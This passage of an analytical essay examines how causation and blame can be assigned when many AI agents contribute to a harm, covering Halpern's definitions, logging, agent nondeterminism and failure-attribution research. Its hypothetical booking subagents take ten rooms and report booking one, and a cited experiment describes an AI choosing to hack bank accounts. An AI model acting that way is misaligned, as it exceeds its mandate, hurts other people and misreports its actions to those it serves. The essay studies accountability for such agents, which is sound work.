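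This model includes more of the facts, and it fits the natural thought that the wedding party lost its rooms to the assistants that took them. But under it, three travellers bear no responsibility even though their assistants did exactly what the others did, a little later. We must also imagine a subagent being turned away from a hotel with ten free rooms. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar worry about Suzy and Billy, since holding Billy's miss fixed means imagining that a perfect throw misses a bottle that is still there. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we allow that and 1/2 if we rule it out as unreasonable. On the same grounds, the twelve early subagents at the hotel would each have a degree of 1 or 1/4.

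Whether a request counts as a cause also depends on small details of the platform. We might imagine that Ana's subagent asked for the one room she wanted, rather than for nothing. If latecomers can take whatever rooms are left, the hotel still fills up, and it again takes four such changes to leave any rooms free. But if the platform refuses every request that it can't meet in full, Ana's subagent and the next eleven take 111 rooms, each latecomer asks for ten and gets nothing, and nine rooms stay empty. The nine extra rooms that her subagent asked for are then a but-for cause. The degree of causation also depends on how we describe the effect. If the wedding party needed thirty rooms and could not have used fewer, the smallest cause is six requests, and each has degree 1/6.

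In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a survey written with lawyers in mind, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no right model. He counts this as a strength because the dispute then becomes which model better represents the world, which he thinks is the right question. That seems fair for the hotel, where we can argue about whether the order of arrival should matter. It is less reassuring when one side in a lawsuit chooses the variables. One of Halpern's examples is a forest fire with two sufficient causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. In the plain model, the two together are the cause. If we add a variable for whether the match burned the forest without any lightning, the lightning alone becomes the cause. Halpern says that someone who builds this model cares only about whether lightning was the cause, as an arsonist's lawyer would.

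The equations also leave out what is normal. Halpern conceded in 2008 that causality must involve more than structural equations, because cases with matching equations can call for different verdicts. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Most people would say that the antidote did not contribute to the victim's survival, but under the 2015 definition it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. To avoid this, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened, which arguably excludes the one where the coffee is poisoned.

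Normality is very useful for judging omissions. A world in which the checking agent does its job is more normal than the actual one, while a world in which the bank rings every supplier is less normal. So we can blame the checking agent without blaming everyone who might have stepped in.

But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and with agents the two may soon differ. If nearly every booking assistant holds ten rooms, then holding ten is normal in the first sense. The alternatives in which four subagents hold fewer are then less normal than what happened, and none of the fifteen requests would count even as part of a cause. By the standard of what a single traveller needs, holding ten is abnormal, and all fifteen requests count as parts of a cause. A harmful habit should not stop being a cause once enough agents have it, so the second sense is the better choice,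 at least here. Choosing it requires a judgement about how agents should behave, which the mathematics was supposed to let us postpone.

Finally, the calculation can be hard. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under his definition is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large model. The hotel case was easy to calculate because its fifteen subagents are interchangeable, but a trace with thousands of different steps would be harder.

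### How people judge human and AI causes

Courts rely partly on common sense about causes, so it matters whether ordinary judgements follow any of these definitions. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that degrees of responsibility qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility. The evidence on AI systems is less clear.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with nearly 700 people from the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to hacking bank accounts. Participants then rated the person and the AI separately from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

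In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to do it by hacking. The second, with about 160, varied who chose the goal and the method. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A fifth experiment, also with 160, described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The average causality ratings were as follows:

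| Story | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking (first experiment) | 42 | 80 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking (second experiment) | 51 | 80 |
| Human orders hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders hacking, human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92 | under 30 |
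| Human asks for money, language model plans hacking, tool carries it out | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whichever role the human had. When one party asked only for money, they rated whoever chose the hacking, human or AI, as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of this, since a person can refuse an order and participants may have doubted that the AI could.

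When the human ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as likely without the human as without the AI. Yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause, a difference that but-for reasoning doesn't explain. They apparently used "cause" to mean something closer to control or intention, although the experimenters asked about blame separately.

The fourth experiment, with 160 participants, added the AI's developer. The developer either released the AI after tests showed it could attack banks, or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. When the AI itself had chosen to hack, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI, even though the developer was much further from the harm. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. This is some evidence against the fear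 that people will hold only the machine responsible.

Each story involves a few parties with different jobs and one obviously criminal act. Participants never had to judge fifteen identical assistants that each did something permitted, so we can't infer from the results how a jury would view the hotel. They were also reading fiction on a screen, with no money at stake.

The fifth experiment should still interest trial lawyers. Participants rated the user at 51 when the story described one piece of software and at 25 when it split the AI into a planner and a tool, though the user made the same request in both. They scored each party on a separate scale, so raising one party's score didn't require lowering another's. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the user's degree of responsibility is the same in both versions, as long as the hacking needed every link in the chain.

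## Why events in distributed systems are hard to reconstruct

In the hotel case, we are told that fifteen subagents each asked for ten rooms and that Ana's was among the first twelve. After a real loss, somebody would have to work this out from whatever records the computers had stored. The definitions of cause don't help with that, because they start from a description of what happened.

### Clocks that disagree

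Sorting log entries from several computers by time can put events in the wrong order, because the computers' clocks differ. Suppose the platform sends a hold to the hotel at 10.000 seconds past the minute, and the message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. The hotel receives it at 10.050, but the hotel's clock is 80 milliseconds behind the platform's, so the hotel stamps the receipt 9.970. In the combined log, the hotel receives the hold 30 milliseconds before the platform sends it.

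This error is obvious, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. Other errors are harder to spot. If a guest reserves a room at the hotel's front desk at 10.060, the hotel stamps the reservation 9.980. Someone who compares that entry with the platform's 10.000 will conclude that the platform sold a room the hotel had already given away, when in fact the platform acted first.

Operators can correct their clocks over the network, usually to within tens of milliseconds. That is accurate enough to order messages that two agents exchange every few seconds, but not fifteen requests that reach a busy platform in the same tenth of a second. Small differences in order can have serious results. Karnow mentions a radiation therapy machine that killed two cancer patients with overdoses in 1986. Its faults included a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several operations finishes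 first.

### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to put many events in order without knowing the time. He treated a system as a set of processes, each of which is a single sequence of events, such as a program running on one machine. An event a "happened before" an event b, written a → b, if one of these is true:

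1. Both belong to the same process, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from a to b. So if a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Lamport writes a → b when event a happened before event b, meaning that a could have affected b. If neither event could have affected the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, even if an accurate clock would put them a minute apart.

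To use this, each process keeps a counter, which Lamport calls a logical clock. The process increases its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached number. Say the platform's counter is at 41 when it sends the hold, and the hotel's is at 17. The hotel raises its counter to 42 and records the receipt with that number. The receipt therefore has a higher number than the sending, however slow the hotel's physical clock is.

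A lower number doesn't prove that an event came first. If a guest's assistant has had no contact with the platform or the hotel and loads a map when its counter is at 3, we can't tell which event came first by comparing 3 with 42. Lamport shows how to put all events in a single order anyway, using an arbitrary rule to break ties. This is useful for computers that only need to agree on some order, but it's poor evidence in a dispute because different choices of counter produce different orders from the same events.

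Vector clocks fix part of this. *Vector Clocks*, an explainer for programmers, describes how each process keeps a list with one counter for every process in the network. If the list is in the order platform, hotel, guest's assistant, the platform sending the hold might be marked [1, 0, 0], the hotel receiving it [1, 1, 0], and the assistant loading the map [0, 0, 1]. One event happened before another exactly when none of its numbers is higher than the matching number in the other list and at least one is lower. So the hold was sent before it was received, but the loading of the map can't be ordered relative to either event. Every program has to keep the list and pass it on, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to strangers and come and go.

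Events that logical clocks leave unordered can still matter. None of the fifteen subagents sent a message to another, so their requests are all concurrent, yet together they filled the hotel. The platform's log shows the order in which the requests arrived, but if Ana claims that hers was sent first and delayed by a slow network, she could support that only with timestamps from accurate ordinary clocks. Requests can arrive in the wrong order even when we know which was sent first. In one of Lamport's examples, a process sends a request to a central scheduler and then messages a second process, which sends its own request. The second request may reach the scheduler before the first.

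People also communicate in ways that computers don't record. Ana might book her rooms and then phone a friend, who tells an assistant to book at the same hotel. Ana's booking would have influenced the friend's, but the counters would show no connection. Lamport warned that the order his method produces can differ from the order users perceive, and he proposed synchronised physical clocks as the remedy.

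### Programs that depend on one another

Even when we know the order of events, a program may fail because of something that happened in another program. Karnow describes a file called WINSOCK.DLL, a library of functions that several companies' Windows programs used to communicate over the Internet. In 1995, when a user installed Microsoft's Internet package, the installer renamed this file WINSOCK.OLD and put Microsoft's version in its place. Other companies' programs couldn't use the new version, so they stopped working.

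Microsoft's package worked with the new file, and the other programs had worked with the old one. When a Netscape program failed, the explanation was in the record of an installation, perhaps weeks earlier, of a product that the user thought of as separate. The user would suspect Netscape, but an engineer who compared every line of its program before and after the failure would have found no difference.

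Karnow's other case is the RZ-1000, a hard drive controller. It worked in most circumstances but occasionally corrupted data under IBM's operating system OS/2 Warp. Other operating systems of the same type didn't cause the problem, so Karnow asks whether the fault was in the controller or in OS/2. He concludes that no reasonable person would have predicted the incompatibility.

Karnow's own footnote contradicts his claim that each part was sound on its own. It quotes a news report that the chip had a flaw, which came to light in 1994, and that a software patch corrected it until the latest version of OS/2 disabled the patch. The case still shows how dependence between parts misleads investigators, since anyone who tried the controller with a different operating system might find nothing wrong. But some people knew about the flaw before the failures Karnow describes, so it is a bad example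 of something nobody could have foreseen.

Agents have similar dependencies. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which several "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, each pass a safety review, but an agent that combines them breaks regulations. For example, one skill might collect customers' addresses for deliveries and another might share mailing lists with advertisers. Either could be lawful by itself, but an agent that passes the addresses from the first to the second leaks private data.

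Hu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of the popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for such packages, fail security review. They count this as a failure of the whole system, but it looks more like many faulty parts that a reviewer could find one at a time. Some harms that people attribute to complex interactions will turn out to have a similarly simple cause.

### Too many combinations to test

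Engineers can't try every combination in advance, so they can't count on recognising a bad one when it comes up. Karnow illustrates this with an example from the writer Lauren Wiener, in which a very simple program has up to twenty commands that a user can repeat and give in any order. With twenty commands, there are 20 sequences of one command, 400 of two and 8,000 of three. Karnow says that testing the program at one second per test would take 300,000 years.

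That figure is right for sequences of ten commands. There are 20¹⁰ of them, or 10,240,000,000,000, and that many seconds is about 324,000 years. Sequences of twenty commands would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Since users can repeat commands for as long as they like, the program as a whole has no total.

A second per test is slow for a computer. At a million tests a second, trying every sequence of ten steps would take about four months, but trying every sequence of twenty would still take around three trillion years. Agents also take instructions as free text, so a user might type far more than twenty different things at each step.

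Engineers don't normally test every case. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, they infer that it will hold five. Karnow quotes two reliability researchers, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who warn that such inferences are unsafe for software, because it fails on specific combinations of events, not when some stress gets too high. A booking program that handles five rooms and ten rooms could still fail at seven. A small repair can also create new failures, so engineers may have to start testing again after each repair. Karnow reports that in 1991 a change to three lines of code in a telecommunications program cut off phone service in California and much of the East Coast.

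This doesn't excuse failing to test the likely combinations. Someone who tested Ana's subagent alone would see it hold ten rooms and leave 110 free, which looks harmless. A single test with twelve copies running at once would have revealed the problem.

After an accident, an investigator needs to try only the sequence of events that happened, not the trillions that could have, so it makes sense to run that sequence again and watch.

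### Runs that don't repeat

With a language-model agent, the second run may turn out differently. One reason is that most agents choose their words partly at random. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a subagent is filling in the number of rooms, and the only plausible tokens are "10", with a score of 3, and "1", with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, it enters "10" in about 73% of runs and "1" in the other 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, it enters "10" in about 88%. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token.

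Runs can differ slightly even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes them all the same, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, because the tokens' scores can vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, it would get 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 but 101 from 0.4 + 0.4 + 100. Real chips round much more finely, but a model does an enormous number of sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

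The order of the sums can depend on other customers' requests, because servers save money by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the calculation is mostly repeatable for a whole batch, but the result for one request depends on what else is in the batch. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When the researchers sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities they got back kept changing. Repeating a run exactly might therefore require other customers' requests, which a provider is unlikely to share. Some providers don't even let users choose the temperature. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users can't set it for GPT-5.

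Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary when the same task is repeated. They paired three models with two scaffolds and ran each pair on 500 programming tasks, ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 runs in total. Across ten runs at the same temperature, the share of tasks a pair solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at zero temperature, and for some pairs they varied more. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

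The overall scores understate how much results can vary on a single task, which is what matters to an investigator. The model DeepSWE-preview, for instance, solved about 34% of tasks on the first attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 53% at least once but only 16% every time, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. A stronger model was more consistent but still had mixed results on 27% of tasks.

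In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked at the individual steps. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any differences came from the model.

Yagubyan compared runs using two scores, each from 0 to 1. One measures how similar the sequences of tools are, and the other measures how closely the arguments (the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool) match. The average was 0.87 for the sequences and 0.69 for the arguments. Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. The final messages to the user were almost never identical.

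He found that differences in arguments had no significant effect on whether the agent completed its task, and he calls them benign. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" may be harmless, but the number of rooms in a hold is also an argument. If Ana's subagent asked for one room in one run and ten in another, the tool sequences would be identical. Ana would get a room both times, so both runs would count as successes, although only the second helped to fill the hotel.

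Yagubyan's models are now old, so his exact figures may not apply to current agents. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs, but the number of valid answers changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which tested agents on newer models, still lists sampling and batching as sources of variation.

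Outside a laboratory, the surroundings change as well. A provider may update a model without telling anyone, so the same name refers to a different model a month later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a statistical test that can detect such changes by comparing samples of a model's probabilities from different dates, but the test can't recover the old model. Web pages change even faster. An investigator who repeats Ana's search in January will find a different number of free rooms at a different price.

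Rerunning an agent is still worthwhile. If a subagent asks for ten rooms in 70 of 100 reruns, investigators learn that it tends to do this, though not what it did on the day of the incident. To test a suspected cause, they need several runs with it and several without it, because the harm might not recur in a single run even with the cause present.

The investigator can replay what happened on the day only if somebody saved the model's responses. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) points out that reusing saved responses makes a program's execution repeatable even if the model is closed to outsiders. Such a replay can show every step exactly as it occurred. But once the investigator changes something, for instance by having the platform refuse the hold, the saved responses no longer apply and the model has to produce new ones.

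### Traces and provenance graphs

Engineers who run large websites already follow a single customer's order through dozens of programs, using a technique called distributed tracing. For each piece of work, the software records an entry called a span, which contains the start and end times, an identifier for the whole task, and a reference to the span that started this one. Other software can assemble the spans into a tree. Ana's request might be the root, with a branch for her subagent and, under that, branches for each model call and the hold. The references show which piece of work started which, even if the computers' clocks disagree.

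For this to work across products, everyone has to label their spans the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. Srinivasan, a law student writing on the blog of the journal that published Karnow's article, thinks this is essentially the technology that courts would need.

A tree of this kind follows one task, but the hotel filled up because of fifteen tasks. Even perfect tracing would produce fifteen separate trees, each showing one assistant's attempt to book rooms and whether it succeeded. Nothing in them would connect Ana with the others.

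A provenance graph is better suited to this. It records where a piece of data came from by linking each result to the actions and earlier data that produced it. If we start from the platform's entry showing no free rooms, the links lead back to all twelve successful holds, and from each hold to a subagent's request. The graph can also link to the model version and to any web page in the subagent's context.

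But a link to a page shows only that the model had it as input. A subagent's context may contain Ana's request, the platform's rules, a dozen reviews and a set of standing instructions, and the graph will link the hold to all of them. Like Lamport's relation, the graph shows what could have influenced the hold. Even with a complete record, investigators must still work out which step was decisive.

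Hu and colleagues want provenance to go further and measure each party's contribution. They define it as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if we remove that party's relevant decisions:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same without the party's decisions)

They also want records of what each party knew or should have known, and of which company maintains which component. They accept that investigators can't observe κ directly and would have to estimate it from traces and reruns. But the measure is the but-for test with probabilities added, so it fails in the hotel case as that test did. Ana's κ is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is everyone else's. The platform's permissive rule does get a κ of 1, but better records won't make the measure single out any of the fifteen requests.

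### Records split between companies

No single party would have the whole record of the hotel case, even if all of them kept good logs.

| Party | What it could store | What it would normally lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company behind Ana's assistant | Her request, the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls | What the other assistants were doing |
| Model provider | The model version and the text it processed | What the harness did with the output |
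| Booking platform | Every hold, the account behind it and the order of arrival | Why a subagent asked for ten rooms |
| Hotel | The holds it received and the rooms left | What happened before the platform sent a hold |

The wedding party, which has to prove its case, has none of this.

Parts of the record may never have been saved, or may have been deleted. A subagent has its own context, and it may return only a short result, such as "room booked", to the agent that started it. If the subagent booked ten rooms instead of one and the harness deletes its context when the job is done, no record remains of why it booked the other nine. Companies may also avoid storing customers' messages to protect privacy, or delete them after a few weeks to save space.

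The gaps are worst where one company's agent passes work to another's. Srinivasan writes that such exchanges are typically opaque and unlogged, and that a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardizes how agents communicate with outside tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardizes how they communicate with one another. A shared message format makes logging easier but doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the messages. A company can also send a task's identifier with its request, but the recipient may ignore it or save its own spans where nobody else can read them.

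Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every hand-over, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She adds that without a standard for identifying agents, even perfect logs won't be enough to trace the responsible developer. Her proposal would fill many of the gaps, but the wedding party would also need a way to make the fifteen travellers' suppliers disclose their logs.

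### Whether agents leave better evidence than people

An agent's decisions may still be easier to reconstruct than a person's. If fifteen human assistants had phoned the hotel, the only record of the calls might be a few notes at the front desk, and witnesses forget and embellish. A harness can store all of a model's input and output. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested made an average of about 31 tool calls per run, few enough to save and read. Investigators can also put a model back in the same situation a hundred times to see how often it makes the same choice, which they can't do with a hotel clerk.

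This is a good argument when one organisation runs all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations operate under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can make all its agents keep traces, use a fixed version of the model and save copies of the web pages they read. It should also store the traces where the agents can't alter them. If it does all this before an accident involving agents, its engineers may understand the accident better than they would one involving staff.

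In a shared marketplace, investigators can count on having records only if the rules require members to keep them and hand them over. On the open internet, getting records depends mostly on luck. A human clerk can testify even if the employer kept no notes, but if nobody stored a subagent's context, there is nothing comparable to question. Even if the context was stored, asking the model to explain its actions produces new text from a new run, and another run may produce a different explanation.

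In the hotel case, the platform's log would identify the accounts, but it wouldn't show whether the subagents asked for ten rooms because of a flaw in a model they shared. That flaw would be a but-for cause if at least four of the subagents had it. To prove that, the wedding party would need the traces of four assistants, possibly from four different companies, and each company would have to have kept its traces.

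## Finding the decisive step in a complete record

Suppose the wedding party is lucky enough that every company behind the fifteen assistants kept every message and tool call, and a court orders the companies to hand over these traces. Somebody still has to read the traces and find where things went wrong. Engineers do a smaller version of this job whenever an agent fails, and since 2025 researchers have been measuring how well people and language models do it.

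### What makes a step decisive

Much of this research builds on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be a run made up of numbered steps, and let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave every earlier step alone and let the later steps follow from the change. Call the new run τ₍ₜ₎. If it succeeds, step t was a decisive error. A run can contain several of these, and the decisive step is the earliest:

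t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step t*.

Suppose the travel assistant searches Thursday's trains instead of Friday's, picks the 8.15, pays for it and sends a confirmation. The search is the decisive step because a correct search would have led to a Friday ticket, even though the assistant spent the money at the payment step and the traveller noticed the mistake in the confirmation.

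This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time, and the trace alone isn't enough to apply it. No Friday search took place, so the trace doesn't show what would have followed one, and somebody has to rerun the remaining steps or guess them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes reruns in which the software feeds the agents the stored results up to the chosen step, makes the correction, and then lets them continue live. Later steps may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the correction.

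So a successful rerun proves little by itself. In one setup that *MASIF* (2026) tested, rerunning failed tasks with the original step left in place already rescued 42.1% of them. A fair test has to subtract this luck, as Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do:

effect of a correction = success rate with the corrected action − success rate with the original action

Under this definition, whether a run has a decisive step can also depend on what we assume happens after a correction. Suppose the assistant searches for the wrong day and later misspells the traveller's name, which makes the ticket invalid. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after a correction are adjusted to be correct, so fixing the search is enough. If we instead let the same agent continue and it misspells the name again, fixing the search isn't enough. Fixing only the name isn't enough either, because the ticket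 is still for the wrong day, so the run has no decisive step.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome, because rerunning from an early step also lets every later step change, which can make a harmless early step look important.

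Suppose one agent copies a fraudster's account number from a fake invoice, a second fails to check it as it should, and a third pays. The earliest step where a correction would save the money is the copying. Chen and colleagues would name the checking agent, because the system could still recover until the check failed. Shah's rule could even lead to the paying agent, if that agent sometimes refuses such payments when rerun. If each agent came from a different company, the choice of definition would determine which company gets the blame.

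### The first test of automatic attribution

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions that an assistant might have to research on the web or in files. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, each for a single question. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Its runs could last well over a hundred steps.

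Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They discussed the cases they were unsure of until everyone agreed, then checked one another's labels for consistent standards. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They didn't rerun anything, so the labels are expert judgements about what a correction would have done.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to find the same agents and steps using three methods. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then kept halving that part in the same way. The figures below are averages over both kinds of system, with and without giving GPT-4o the right answer to the original question.

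| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify which agent had misled the others, but this method was worse than chance at finding the decisive step. Reading step by step was barely better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

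The methods did better at the easier task of identifying which agent failed most often across all the Magentic-One failures, and every method got it right. That result can help an engineer decide what to fix first, but it can't settle a court case about a single failure, which a different agent may have caused.

### Where accuracy stands now

Part of the problem was that the 2025 logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of these runs, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, settings and a working copy of each system. With complete records, an agent that could look up individual steps named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting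 it rerun suspected steps raised the step score only to 33%, although these reruns stopped after the next three steps.

The highest scores on the original 184 runs come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its program works out which earlier steps each step took information from, then follows these links back from the final error. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. These two searches yield up to four candidate steps, and the program asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. It found the right step in 33% of the Magentic-One runs and 50% of the others, or about 45% overall.

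These are the researchers' own figures, and nobody reran a task to check the answers. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four published methods and couldn't match the reported scores for any of them, so some caution is reasonable. When several repairs seem to work, Liao and colleagues also use rules about responsibility to choose between them, which may be sensible but are partly about whom to blame. For instance, one rule separates the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out.

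Canale and Soulis tested thirteen models much newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. The agents had to pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock, and their runs averaged 66 steps. Each tested model read a failed run and proposed a different action for one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step and ran the original agent five times with the replacement and five times without it.

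Grok 4.7 had the largest effect, at 51 percentage points, and the smallest was 32. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. In five of the runs, no model's proposal prevented the failure. So a current model can often find a step where one better action would have prevented the failure, at least in a tidy simulation that researchers can rewind. That is much better than the scores from 2025 suggest, but this test is easier because it accepts any step where a correction works, not only the earliest.

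### How far the experts agree

A score of 45% means agreement with human labels in 45% of cases, so it matters how reliable the labels are. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of the runs they labelled. Chen and colleagues compared their annotators' independent answers, before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

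*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement among three experts who could mark as many steps as they liked in 289 runs. Of the steps that any expert marked as causing a failure, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. The paper concludes that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that models seem bad at this task partly because the tests accept only one.

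I expect some of that disagreement would disappear if the experts were asked which correction would have rescued the run, but I can't ask them again. Their instructions did not include that question, and experts with different ideas of a good strategy will object to different steps. One may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code.

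But reruns don't always produce a single answer either. In one failure that Canale and Soulis studied, an agent had to email a customer about compensation, and the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the thirteen models proposed a better email at step 43, which led to success in at least four of five reruns, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to success in three of five reruns, compared with none. If three of five is enough, the decisive step is 34, and otherwise it is 43. The definition assumes a correction either leads to success or doesn't, so someone has to choose how many reruns must succeed.

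### One culprit in the hotel

Ana's trace is short. Her subagent searches for the hotel, reads the platform's rules, holds ten rooms and reports that it has booked a room. The run succeeded by Ana's standard, so it has no decisive step. To find one, we have to count a run as failed if the subagent takes more rooms than the traveller wanted. The decisive step is then the hold of ten rooms, both in Ana's run and in the runs of the other eleven subagents that got rooms.

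The wedding party cares about a different failure, the full hotel. To look for its decisive step, we have to join the fifteen traces into one record and test the steps again. As with the but-for test, correcting any one hold leaves the hotel full, as long as the platform lets latecomers take whatever rooms remain. So none of the holds is decisive, and the formula can't be used to identify an earliest decisive hold.

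A method that must name one decisive step will name one even when no single step was decisive. If asked when it became inevitable that the hotel would fill, it would pick the twelfth hold, which took the last ten rooms. But the twelfth subagent did only what the first eleven had done. Someone reading only the answer wouldn't know that it depended on the order in which the subagents arrived.

*DoVer* (2025) notes that many failures have more than one workable repair. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for every minimal set of corrections that makes a failed run succeed. These sets show whether two messages both need fixing or fixing either is enough, which a list of suspects ranked by score can't show.

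Their program tests single steps, then pairs, skipping any pair ruled out by a graph of which steps depend on which. In 90 small artificial workflows, it found every correct set with an average of 25 reruns, compared with 56 for testing all single steps and pairs. But it needs a good graph. When the researchers hid a tenth of the links, it found the complete answer only about 55% of the time.

In the hotel, it takes four corrections to leave any rooms free. A program that stops at pairs would test 15 single holds and 105 pairs and find nothing. Testing every set of up to four holds means 1,940 combinations, or 9,700 reruns at five per combination. An investigator who notices that the subagents are interchangeable can instead correct any one hold, then any two, three and four. That shortcut usually won't work for real agents with different models and instructions.

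### Sharing the blame among steps

If no step is decisive alone, we could give each one a share. Most methods that do this use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Start with every step corrected, then put the original mistakes back one at a time, in a random order. Each mistake gets the blame for whatever change it makes when it goes back in. Its share is the average over all possible orders:

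φᵢ = average of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is the set of mistakes already put back before mistake i, and v is the probability of the harm with those mistakes in place.

Shah shows why this helps when a failure needs two mistakes together. If we test each mistake while leaving the other in place, each seems fully responsible, and the shares add up to about 2. If we test each while the other is free to come out right, neither seems to matter. The Shapley value gives each mistake half the responsibility. In an artificial example whose correct total was 0.91, Shah's program gave the two mistakes 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0. Shah tested the program only on artificial examples of this kind, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

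In the hotel example, the harm appears when the twelfth oversized hold is restored. Each of the fifteen holds is equally likely to be the twelfth in a random order, so each gets 1/15 of the blame, or $2,000 of the $30,000 loss. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the full loss.

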